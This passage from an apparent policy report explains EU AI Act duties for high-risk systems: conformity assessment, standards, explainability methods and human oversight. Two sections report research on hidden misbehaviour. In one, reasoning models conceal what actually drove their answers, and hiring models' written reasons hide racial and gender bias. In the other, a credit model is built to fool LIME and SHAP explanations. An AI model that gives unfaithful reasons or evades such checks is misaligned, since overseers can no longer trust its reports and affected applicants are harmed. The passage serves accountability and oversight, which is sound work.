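The Act also gives smaller firms some relief, and the 2026 amendment widened it. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), and "small mid-caps" that have outgrown that category, may complete the technical file on a simplified form that the Commission must produce. Both may scale their quality management to the size of the organisation. SMEs without partner or linked companies may also meet some elements of Article 17 in a simplified way, an option that the 2024 Act reserved for microenterprises. The requirements for the system itself stay the same, which is important because a company with twenty employees can sell a model that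 scores millions of people.

### Assessing and declaring conformity

Before the sale, the vendor must put the system through a conformity assessment. Most providers of Annex III systems do this themselves.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems other than biometrics, such as credit scoring, recruitment and benefits | The provider |
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
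| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

The credit vendor carries out its own assessment under Annex VI in three parts. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical file to see whether the model meets the Act's requirements. It then checks that its design process and monitoring plans match the file.

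If the vendor is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it declares under its sole responsibility that the system complies with the Act. The declaration includes the signatory's name and job title. By drawing it up, the vendor assumes responsibility for compliance, which makes it harder to blame a contractor later. Authorities can request a copy for ten years. The vendor also adds the CE marking, in digital form if it supplies the software digitally.

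Finally, the vendor must register itself and the system in the EU database, which also lists exempt systems. Most entries are public, but an applicant who doesn't know the vendor's name may struggle to find the right one. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and critical-infrastructure systems go into national registers.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so a vendor that expects to refit its model every year has good reason to describe the refits in the original file as planned changes.

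### After the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor how its system performs throughout its life, following a plan that forms part of the technical file. The credit vendor must therefore collect evidence from banks and other sources and check whether the model still complies. The 2024 Act required the Commission to adopt a detailed template for the plan by February 2026. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin.

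If the vendor has reason to think the system does not comply, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the banks where applicable. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the vendor must also investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where they occurred. Some providers, mainly those whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, report to the AI Office instead. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The final deadlines run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

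| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident, including a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider may first send an incomplete report of the incident. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the bodies that protect them.

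These rules are harder to apply to credit scoring than to a crash. The most likely serious incident for the vendor is unlawful discrimination, which may be visible only as a pattern across thousands of refusals. The bank has the records of those refusals, and Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. A vendor that receives little information from its customers could meet the reporting deadlines and still miss the discrimination.

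### How much is the provider's own assessment worth?

Like self-classification, self-assessment lets the company with the most to gain make the judgement, and no outsider has to read the technical documentation before banks start using the system to score people. A notified body would be harder to satisfy because it can demand further tests and examine the datasets where necessary, and its certificates for Annex III systems expire after at most four years unless it renews them.

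The content of the requirements adds to this concern. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified. Only a minority directly addressed risks specific to AI, such as incomplete training data, while most required the provider to run a process or produce a document. A provider can do much of this properly and still sell a poor model. But these requirements can still be useful, because regular risk reviews can lead the provider to discover a fault, and an inspector cannot check anything without documents.

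As with classification, the main safeguard is the evidence the provider leaves, in this case a signed statement that an authority can later check against the file, the data and, if necessary, the code. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other Annex III areas after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

This defence depends on authorities inspecting systems, and by the time they do, people may already have been refused loans. It also assumes that the vendor and the inspector judge the system by the same criteria. The Act requires an outside assessment of biometric systems if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, but credit-scoring vendors assess their own systems either way.

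### Harmonised standards

Harmonised standards are meant to provide a measure of whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The Commission requests them from European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC, reviews the results, and cites those it accepts in the Official Journal. A system that follows a cited standard is then presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not use them must explain in its technical file how it met the requirements instead, and cannot rely on the presumption if an authority disagrees.

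The European Commission requested standards on subjects including risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, according to its *General FAQ*. It made the request in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and, according to the European Parliament, an extended deadline of August 2025.

The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC had published it by the end of July 2026, but it gained its legal status on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard concerns how a provider organises its work, and a well-organised provider can still set a lenient threshold for errors. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

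Following EN 18286 also may not give a provider a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) applies the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. A paragraph added in 2026 mentions a presumption for both sections, but it concerns standards that combine the AI Act with product legislation. An authority would probably still accept use of the standard as good evidence of compliance with Article 17.

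The standards most relevant to explainability and oversight are unfinished. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists three parts of a planned "trustworthiness framework", on logging, transparency and human oversight, as under development. The logging part is available as a draft, and Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the enquiry stage, when standards bodies collect comments. A vendor designing a system now for 2028 therefore has to decide what to log, and how a loan officer will oversee the model, without knowing what the final standards will recommend.

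If the standards remain late, the Commission can write common specifications, which carry the same presumption. It can do so only if no standard covering the requirement has been cited and none is expected within a reasonable period.

### Should standards bodies deal with rights?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how these standards are made. It argued that a few large companies dominate the work, and that the public cannot find out whom the experts represent or read the minutes of their meetings. Citing the Court of Justice's 2016 ruling in *James Elliott Construction*, it also argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law and should be as open as other law. Access also costs money. DIN, the German standards body, lists the draft standard on logging at prices from €90.50 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

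In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting closely and check the finished standards. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, and about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. After the Commission cites a standard, Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that an outside group, the consumer organisation ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

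This response is reasonable on quality control but weak on secrecy. The European Commission describes standardisation as a private activity, and its digital department had told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. One consumer group's involvement in one standard does not show that the committee is balanced.

Even a more open committee would have difficulty with rights. Engineers can standardise how to measure the difference in refusal rates between women and men, but how large a difference the law should tolerate is a political and legal question. A standard that sets the limit leaves that question to a private body, while one that only prescribes the measurement lets each vendor set its own limit, subject to discrimination law and an inspector's later assessment. The Act lists failure to address fundamental rights adequately as one ground for replacing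 standards with common specifications, but the Commission can no longer do this once it has cited a standard for the requirement. The Commission therefore has the most influence over how a standard treats rights before citing it.

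## How explainable must a high-risk system be to the firm that uses it?

Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 430 for an applicant, 20 points below the cut-off. The officer needs to know what 430 means, how often similar scores are wrong, and whether anything about this applicant makes the score unreliable. It would also help to know why the score is 430, but the Act is much less definite about that.

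### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 requires both interpretable output and instructions for use, so a good manual does not make up for a system whose scores nobody can interpret.

How transparent a system must be depends on the obligations of providers and deployers in Section 3 of Chapter III. For instance, the bank must oversee the system and monitor how it works, so the vendor has to supply what the bank needs for those tasks. The applicant's right to an explanation is in Article 86, outside that section, so a vendor could argue that Article 13 does not oblige it to help the bank explain refusals. However, few banks would want to buy a system on those terms. The required instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output".

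The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and deployers must be able to understand them. A complicated model is hard to describe both concisely and completely. For a bank, one solution is a short guide for loan officers and a detailed reference document for the risk department.

The table lists what the instructions must contain at minimum, based on the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, and gives examples of what a credit vendor might write.

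| Required item | What a credit vendor might write |
|---|---|
| Identity and contact details of the provider and any EU representative | The vendor's name, address and support line |
| Intended purpose | Scoring individuals who apply for consumer loans, not tenants or companies |
| Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them | The share of defaults that the model detects, and a warning that it is less accurate in a recession |
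| Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse | The model underrates recent immigrants with short credit files |
| Capabilities for explaining the output, where applicable | Each score comes with the three inputs that lowered it most |
| Performance for specific people or groups, when appropriate | Error rates by age group and sex |
| Specifications for input data and relevant information about the training and test data, when appropriate | Income means monthly income after tax; the training data cover Spanish borrowers |
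| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | The default rate among past borrowers in each band of scores |
| Changes planned at the first conformity assessment, if any | The vendor will refit the model every year |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | A screen on which the officer can correct an input and recalculate the score |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | Required hardware and the schedule of updates |
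| How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | How to export the record of a particular application |

The qualifications "where applicable" and "when appropriate" give the vendor some discretion. It could decide that reporting error rates for different groups is not appropriate. That would be hard to defend for a system that scores the general public, especially as the vendor must already report accuracy for particular groups in its technical file.

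### What the article leaves open

Under Article 13, a vendor may sell a neural network with millions of parameters if the bank can interpret the scores and use them properly. The article doesn't ban opaque models, and it doesn't prescribe or mention any explanation method, such as feature attribution or counterfactuals.

The Act sets no accuracy threshold either. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions along with the metrics used. The choice of metric matters because if 50 of 1,000 borrowers default, a model that predicts that everyone will repay is 95% accurate but detects no defaults. The vendor could truthfully declare the 95%, so the bank should also ask what share of defaulters the model detects and how many reliable borrowers it rejects. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods,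 but the Act does not require systems to reach a minimum score on them.

The meaning of "interpret" is also uncertain. On a modest reading, the officer can interpret a score of 430 if the instructions give the default rate for past borrowers with similar scores. On a more demanding reading, the officer must also be able to find out which facts about this applicant lowered the score. The wording gives the modest reading some support, because the provider has to describe the system's capabilities for explanation only "where applicable", which implies that some systems have none. But Article 14 requires the system to let its overseers detect anomalies, and the officer can't tell from a default rate that the model has counted a repaid loan as a debt. For credit scoring, the demanding reading seems better. No court has ruled on the question, because the duties don't apply yet.

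Technical standards could settle some of this. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the committee writing them still had logging, transparency and human oversight in a single draft, which it had sent to the Commission before opening it to public comment. Transparency now has its own part. According to the summary under *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 2* in StandICT.eu's online list of standards, that part contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector. A standard that has to suit both medical devices and credit scores is unlikely to specify which explanation method the vendor should use.

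The international document ISO/IEC TS 6254 already offers practical guidance on explainable AI, according to BMTA (2025), a British measurement and testing association. A vendor may find it useful, but following it does not give the vendor a presumption of conformity. The Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on applying the high-risk requirements in practice, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

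### A model simple enough to read

The most direct way to meet Article 13 is to sell a model that the bank's staff can read. For example, suppose the vendor's entire model is this formula, with income and debt in euros:

Score = 500 + 0.05 × monthly income − 0.01 × debt − 40 × missed payments

The bank approves applicants who score at least 450. One applicant earns €2,000 a month, owes €9,000 and has missed two payments. The score is 500 + 100 − 90 − 80 = 430, so the bank refuses the loan.

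The officer can check every step. If €2,000 of the recorded debt is a loan the applicant has already repaid, the correct debt is €7,000, the correct score is 450, and the bank should approve the application. The officer can also question the formula, for instance whether a payment missed during a hospital stay should lower the score by 40 points.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that developers should prefer interpretable models for important decisions. If a separate explanation matched an opaque model perfectly, it could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere. Rudin also disputed the belief that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the data is a table of meaningful inputs such as income and debt.

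The argument is strong for credit scoring, where the inputs are mostly of this kind. It is weaker for systems that read free text, such as CVs, because nobody has a short formula for judging a paragraph about someone's career. Even a simple formula can be hard to use if it has 200 inputs, because the officer could check the arithmetic but would struggle to see which inputs mattered. A readable model can also be unfair, although the unfairness is easier to see.

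### Attribution and counterfactuals

If the model is too complicated to read, the vendor can add a method that explains individual outputs. One such approach, *feature attribution*, divides a score among the inputs. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, starts from the average score and adds or subtracts points for each input to arrive at the applicant's score.

In the example, the average applicant earns €2,600, owes €5,000 and has missed 0.5 payments, which gives a score of 560. The refused applicant scores 130 points lower.

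| Input | Applicant | Average | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,000 | €2,600 | 0.05 × (−600) | −30 |
| Debt | €9,000 | €5,000 | −0.01 × 4,000 | −40 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −40 × 1.5 | −60 |
| Total | | | | −130 |

Missed payments therefore did the most to put this applicant below the average.

SHAP's method comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a payoff among players. SHAP replaces the average applicant's values with the real applicant's one at a time, records how much the score changes at each step, and averages the changes for each input over every possible order. The order makes no difference in this formula, because a missed payment changes the score by 40 points whatever the person earns. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) call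 such a model additive because it is a sum of parts that each depend on one input. For additive models, SHAP's contributions exactly describe how the score responds to each input.

LIME, another attribution method, creates many artificial applicants who resemble the real one, gets the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the closest matches. In the example, it would approximately recover the weights 0.05, −0.01 and −40. LIME therefore estimates how the score changes near this applicant, whereas SHAP divides up the difference between the applicant's score and an average score.

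A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to a different decision. With one missed payment instead of two, the applicant would have scored 470 and received the loan. With €2,000 less debt, the score would have been exactly 450, which is also enough. An extra €400 of monthly income would also have been enough, as would €200 more income combined with €1,000 less debt.

These answers are useful for different things. The applicant can't undo the missed payments, which made the largest contribution, but may be able to reduce the debt. An officer checking the file for errors would probably find the attribution more helpful, since it shows which entries to verify first. The vendor also has to decide which of the many possible counterfactuals the system displays. If the system always picked the smallest change, the vendor would have to define whether a €400 change in income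 is smaller than a €2,000 change in debt.

### Why real models are harder to explain

Modern credit models often combine inputs in ways that a sum of separate effects cannot capture. Suppose a model deducts 100 points from anyone who has both debts above €8,000 and a missed payment, but nothing from people with only one of these problems. If the baseline is someone with neither problem, SHAP assigns −50 points to the debt and −50 to the missed payment, because it averages over the two orders in which the problems can be added, and the one added second accounts for the whole deduction. Bringing the debt below €8,000 would restore all 100 points, so an officer who took the −50 as the effect of the debt would underestimate it by half.

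SHAP values can mislead users about the direction of an input's effect as well as its size. Günther and colleagues examined charts of SHAP values for age in a model that predicts heart disease. In one case, the values rose with age among similar patients, so a doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But when the researchers increased only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The contributions of other inputs also changed with age, and the chart for age did not show those changes.

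#### Different methods, different answers

Suppose instead that the model deducts 100 points from anyone who owes more than €8,000, and that the applicant owes €9,000. If LIME varies the debt by no more than €500, the score never changes, so LIME gives debt no weight. SHAP, comparing the applicant with someone who owes €5,000, gives debt −100 points. Both results are correct, but an officer who saw only one of them could easily misunderstand the model.

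Such disagreements are common in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The six explanation methods they compared on four datasets also often disagreed, for instance about which inputs mattered most. Practitioners had no principled way to resolve the conflicts and tended to rely on personal rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. The sample is small and consists of specialists. A loan officer would be worse off, because the vendor's system will probably show only one method's explanation and the officer won't know that another method would have disagreed.

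#### The choice of baseline

SHAP's results also depend on the group it compares the applicant with. When the baseline was the average applicant, missed payments lowered the score most, by 60 points. Now suppose the vendor uses the bank's mortgage customers instead, who earn €3,800 a month on average but have the same average debt and missed payments as the average applicant. Their average score is 620. The applicant's low income now lowers the score by 90 points, debt by 40 and missed payments by 60, so low income becomes the main reason for the same score of 430.

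Both baselines are valid. Comparing this person with all applicants shows how they differ from other people seeking loans, while comparing them with mortgage customers might suit a bank that wants to sell mortgages. But the officer cannot interpret "−60" without knowing which baseline was used. A vendor that displays SHAP values should state the baseline in the instructions, and the bank has good reason to insist on this because Article 13 requires information for interpreting the output.

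#### Correlated inputs

Explanations also become unreliable when inputs are correlated. If every applicant in the data spent exactly a quarter of their income on rent, the vendor could replace "0.05 × monthly income" with "0.2 × monthly rent" without changing anyone's score. The applicant pays €500 in rent and the average applicant pays €650, so the explanation would then attribute −30 points to low rent, even though paying more rent is unlikely to make someone a safer borrower. A third version could split the 30 points equally between income and rent.

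Real inputs are rarely this closely related, but income, rent, postcode and education are often related enough to cause the same problem. The explanation describes the formula that training happened to produce, though another formula might have predicted equally well. This matters most for discrimination, because a model that never receives an applicant's ethnic origin can still disadvantage an ethnic group through postcodes. An attribution will list only the postcode, so the officer would have to know the neighbourhood to suspect discrimination.

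#### Flattering explanations

Several methods and baselines are defensible, so a vendor can try a few and, without falsifying any numbers, display the one that makes its product look best. For example, if it worries that its model relies too heavily on age, it can compare the applicant with people of about the same age, and the reported contribution of age will nearly disappear.

A model can also be built to produce misleading explanations. LIME and common versions of SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial cases, many of which look unlike anyone in the real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that detected these cases and treated them differently. On a German credit dataset, their model based its decisions on gender for real applicants, but on how much of the applicant's income the loan would consume for artificial ones. The explanations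 could then point to the loan burden and hide the discrimination, although the trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, not that vendors use it. A vendor that used it would breach the requirement that its instructions be correct, and an authority with access to the system could detect the attack by changing the gender on real applications and comparing the scores. The bank can run the same test if the vendor lets it recalculate scores with altered inputs. This test is a better safeguard than a more elaborate chart because it examines the model's behaviour directly. It will still miss discrimination through postcodes and other proxies, which can be detected only by comparing outcomes across groups.

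### Reasons written by a language model

Systems built on large language models can produce explanations that are much easier to read. If a recruiter asks why a candidate was ranked seventh, the system might answer that the candidate "has strong technical skills but limited experience of managing people". But the model generates this explanation in the same way as its other text, by predicting plausible words, and nothing in that process ensures that the stated reason determined the ranking.

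In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. Multiple-choice questions with planted hints also differ from real recruitment. The method is still sound, because the hint demonstrably changed the answer.

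*Race and Gender Bias as an Example of Unfaithful Chain of Thought in the Wild* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) studies hiring, which is closer to the Act's concerns. Language models assessed CVs that differed only in details suggesting the candidate's race or gender. When the prompts included realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias, so a recruiter who read every explanation would have found only ordinary remarks about skills and experience. The bias was visible only when matched CVs were compared.

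Stated reasons can still be true despite these findings. If a system gives a missing licence as the reason for a candidate's low ranking, the recruiter can check the CV to see whether the licence is missing, but cannot tell from the written reason whether that caused the low ranking. The vendor can test this by adding the licence to the CV, running the system several times, and seeing whether the ranking improves. It should repeat the test on many CVs before telling employers that the written reasons explain the rankings. A vendor that makes this claim without testing it risks breaching the requirement that the instructions be correct.

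A vendor that builds a high-risk service on another company's model is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but it may depend on the model's supplier for the technical information needed to show that it does. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, using the example of a recruitment service that relies on a third-party model to extract information from CVs, compare candidates with the job description and draw up a shortlist. They worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for providers.

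Some of this opacity is commercial, because the supplier keeps its model's details secret. An open model would remove much of that secrecy, but the vendor still couldn't read the model's reasoning from billions of numerical parameters. Punzi and colleagues point out that the missing information affects everyone further down the chain, making it harder for the employer to oversee the system, with consequences for the candidate. Their list of questions can help a vendor find the gaps before it promises an employer too much, but it can't make a supplier answer, and they leave testing it empirically to future work.

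How explainable a recruitment system is also depends on how it compares candidates. Older software counted and weighted keywords, which a recruiter could inspect, but it missed candidates who described the same skill in different words. Newer systems turn each CV and job description into a long list of numbers and measure how similar the lists are, or have a language model recommend a score. These systems capture more of the meaning but are harder to audit. A vendor can avoid some of this difficulty by using a language model only to extract facts, such as years of experience and qualifications, and then ranking candidates with a readable formula. A recruiter could then find out why a candidate received a particular rank by checking the extracted facts against the CV and the ranking against the formula. The whole system would still be high-risk, and the formula might leave out qualities that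 the language model would have taken into account.

### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an "Explanation Card" to each automated explanation, stating in ordinary language which conclusions the reader may draw and which would be mistaken. They argue that people naturally read more into an explanation than it contains. If a bank tells a 32-year-old applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000, she will probably assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money. With a complicated model, either assumption could be wrong.

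To make the card, the provider examines the model's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's. It checks whether larger improvements would also lead to approval, how far the other inputs can change before the advice stops working, and whether similar applicants would receive the same advice. Software can then generate the card by inserting the results into a template.

The researchers demonstrated this with a decision tree, a model that reaches a decision through a series of yes-or-no questions, trained on a public dataset of German loans. According to the card, a refused applicant could get the loan by opening a savings account and saving 100 deutschmarks, but only if they do not open a current account. Their housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision. An applicant would be unlikely to guess that opening a current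 account might lead to a refusal. The bank's staff might also question whether they want to use a model that behaves like this, a doubt that the counterfactual alone would not have raised.

The card for SHAP is more technical. The researchers designed it for a doctor checking a prediction of heart disease. It shows the SHAP values of the 50 most similar patients, and two lines that mark the largest and smallest changes in the prediction when the software varies one input, such as age. The doctor can use the chart to judge roughly how age affects the prediction only if the lines are close together.

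Günther and colleagues also show mathematically why this additional information is needed. They call an explanation "informative" only if it reveals something about how the model behaves beyond the one case it describes. They prove that a counterfactual is uninformative if it holds neither for small changes to the suggested values nor for applicants similar to the original one. For example, telling an applicant that they need exactly €14,000 is correct but useless if they would be refused with €13,900 or €14,100.

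For SHAP, the relevant measure is how much each input's contribution varies among people who have the same value for that input. If this variance is at most ε on average within a region, an additive model can reproduce the real one there with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of inputs. This limit rises from 9ε with three inputs to 900ε with 30, so the guarantee is weak for models with many inputs. The provider can instead measure the actual error, which may be much smaller.

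The researchers suggest that the cards could help providers comply with Article 13. This is plausible, since a card explains what an explanation means and where it fails. But the instructions for use describe the whole system, while a card covers one output. The vendor would therefore build the cards into the software and use the instructions to teach the bank's staff how to read them. The bank could also use the cards when an applicant asks for an explanation.

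The researchers have not yet tested the cards on users, so it is unknown whether readers would benefit. A loan officer with forty files to process may ignore the caveats, and readers need some skill with charts to understand the heart-disease card. Each explanation method also needs its own kind of card, adapted to its readers, and the researchers offer none for explanations that language models write.

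The card also lets the provider control the evidence. A provider could choose a region so small that almost any model looks simple within it, and then truthfully report that the explanation is reliable there. The card states the size of the region, so an attentive bank could notice. But the bank would have to compare the region with its own applicants to judge whether it is large enough to be useful.

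## What does the law require of human oversight, and from whom?

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign that oversight to suitable people. For example, a loan officer who sees that a score is wrong can help the applicant only if the software and the bank both let the officer act.

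### What the provider must make possible

Human oversight under Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy, so it is no substitute for removing bias from the model.

Oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A tool that advises an officer on €500 overdrafts needs less oversight than one that refuses mortgages by itself. Article 14 doesn't specify how much oversight each level of risk requires, so the vendor has to decide and defend that decision if an authority asks.

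The vendor can build measures into the system where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the bank to carry out, or do both. For example, it could program the system to hold every refusal for a day, or instruct the bank to have a second officer read every refusal within 20 points of the cut-off. It must identify the measures before the sale. Punzi and colleagues suggest that providers also ask whether the measures they leave to the deployer are feasible, and whether provider and deployer have a way to refine those measures as new risks emerge.

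Even if the vendor leaves most of the measures to the bank, the system itself must give the people who oversee it five abilities.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean in the credit case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | The officer knows that scores are unreliable for short credit files, and can see that refusals have doubled since Monday |
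| Remain aware of automation bias | The software asks for the officer's own view before it shows the score |
| Interpret the output correctly | The officer can look up what a score of 430 means and which inputs lowered it |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The officer can approve an applicant who scored below the cut-off |
| Intervene in the system's operation or stop it | A stop button sends waiting applications to staff instead of refusing them |

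The provider must provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple system may need simpler tools. The requirement on automation bias is also modest, since the vendor must enable officers to stay aware that they may rely too much on the score, but not prevent them from doing so. A warning in the manual might satisfy the wording, although a vendor that takes the article's aim seriously would design the screen to discourage overreliance.

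The stop function must halt the system in a safe state. For credit scoring, whether the state is safe depends partly on what happens to unfinished applications. If the software treats an application without a score as a refusal, using the stop function would harm the applicants it was meant to protect.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

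Suppose a stadium uses cameras to look for banned fans, and data-protection law allows this. Two trained stewards would each have to check a match separately before the stadium turned anyone away. Countersigning the first steward's conclusion would not count as a separate check. The system's logs must identify who checked the match, so that an authority can later ask them what they did.

The two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of biometric identification systems, and a false match can lead to an arrest.

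### What the deployer must add

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly who this person is. The Act does leave the choice to the deployer and prescribes no job title, qualification or maximum caseload.

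Research on what overseers need helps in applying the four conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework developed from a seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. Overseers first need relevant information that they can notice and interpret. To intervene, they need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible given the time, effort and cost involved. Gaube and colleagues also warn that productivity targets can reward staff for accepting the system's output quickly. For example, a bank that pays its officers by the number of files they close undermines the training it has given them.

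The law is less clear about how much of the vendor's oversight plan the bank must carry out, but the bank probably has to implement the measures in it. Article 26(1) requires the bank to take appropriate measures to ensure that it follows the instructions for use, and the vendor must describe the oversight measures in those instructions. Article 26(3) preserves the bank's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing" the measures, which presupposes that it will implement them. If the instructions call for a second reading of refusals, the bank can probably choose which officer does it, but probably can't omit it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers must specify oversight measures but that deployers don't have to implement them, which seems too lenient given these provisions.

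Gardhouse and colleagues are more convincing when they describe the deployer's oversight duties as light-touch. If the vendor's instructions call only for a qualified person to review the results, the bank can follow them while doing very little.

### Which failures belong to whom?

The table applies this division to failures that could occur in the credit case.

| Failure | Who is responsible | Reason |
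|---|---|---|
| The software has no override function | Vendor | Overseers must be able to override the output |
| The software lets officers refuse high scorers but not approve low scorers | Vendor | Officers cannot reverse the outputs most likely to harm applicants |
| The vendor specifies a check that requires records no bank has | Vendor | The measure is not appropriate for a deployer to implement |
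| Officers have two minutes per file | Bank | They lack the necessary support |
| Officers may not approve anyone below the cut-off | Bank | They lack the necessary authority |
| Officers don't know that scores are unreliable for short credit files | Vendor if the instructions omit this; bank if it did not train its staff | The overseer needs both the information and the training |

A bank may allow only a senior team to approve applications that score below the cut-off. That team then oversees the system, and the bank must give it the time and information to do so. The bank can't treat junior officers as overseers if they can only pass on the refusal.

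Some failures of oversight are partly the vendor's fault and partly the bank's. Suppose a refusal takes one click, while an approval against the score takes ten minutes and four written justifications. Officers are able and formally authorised to override the score, but few will do so at the end of a long day. If the vendor designed the form, it is hard to say that its system can be effectively overseen. If the bank added the justifications or set targets that leave no time for them, the fault is at least partly the bank's.

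### Three forms of oversight

Oversight can mean three jobs. An officer may review every decision, so that no refusal goes out without approval. The system may instead send refusals by itself while an officer monitors it and can step in. Or someone may oversee the system as a whole by studying its results over weeks or months and then changing the cut-off, asking the vendor to retrain the model, or suspending use of the system.

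Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare human oversight to a gate when a person must approve every decision, and to a switch when a person can step in. The difference is easy to see when an officer who handles applications is off sick. Applications pile up if the officer must approve every decision, but refusals still go out if the officer only monitors the system.

Monitoring after a delay can still be oversight of individual decisions rather than of the system as a whole. If a bank holds each day's refusals until midnight, an officer can withdraw one before the applicant receives it. Someone who first reads the refusals a month later is too late to stop them, but can still improve future decisions.

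Still, looking at the whole system reveals patterns that individual files do not, such as a higher refusal rate in one district. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend combining real-time oversight with this systemic oversight and with compliance oversight, in which someone checks that the firm meets its legal and contractual obligations.

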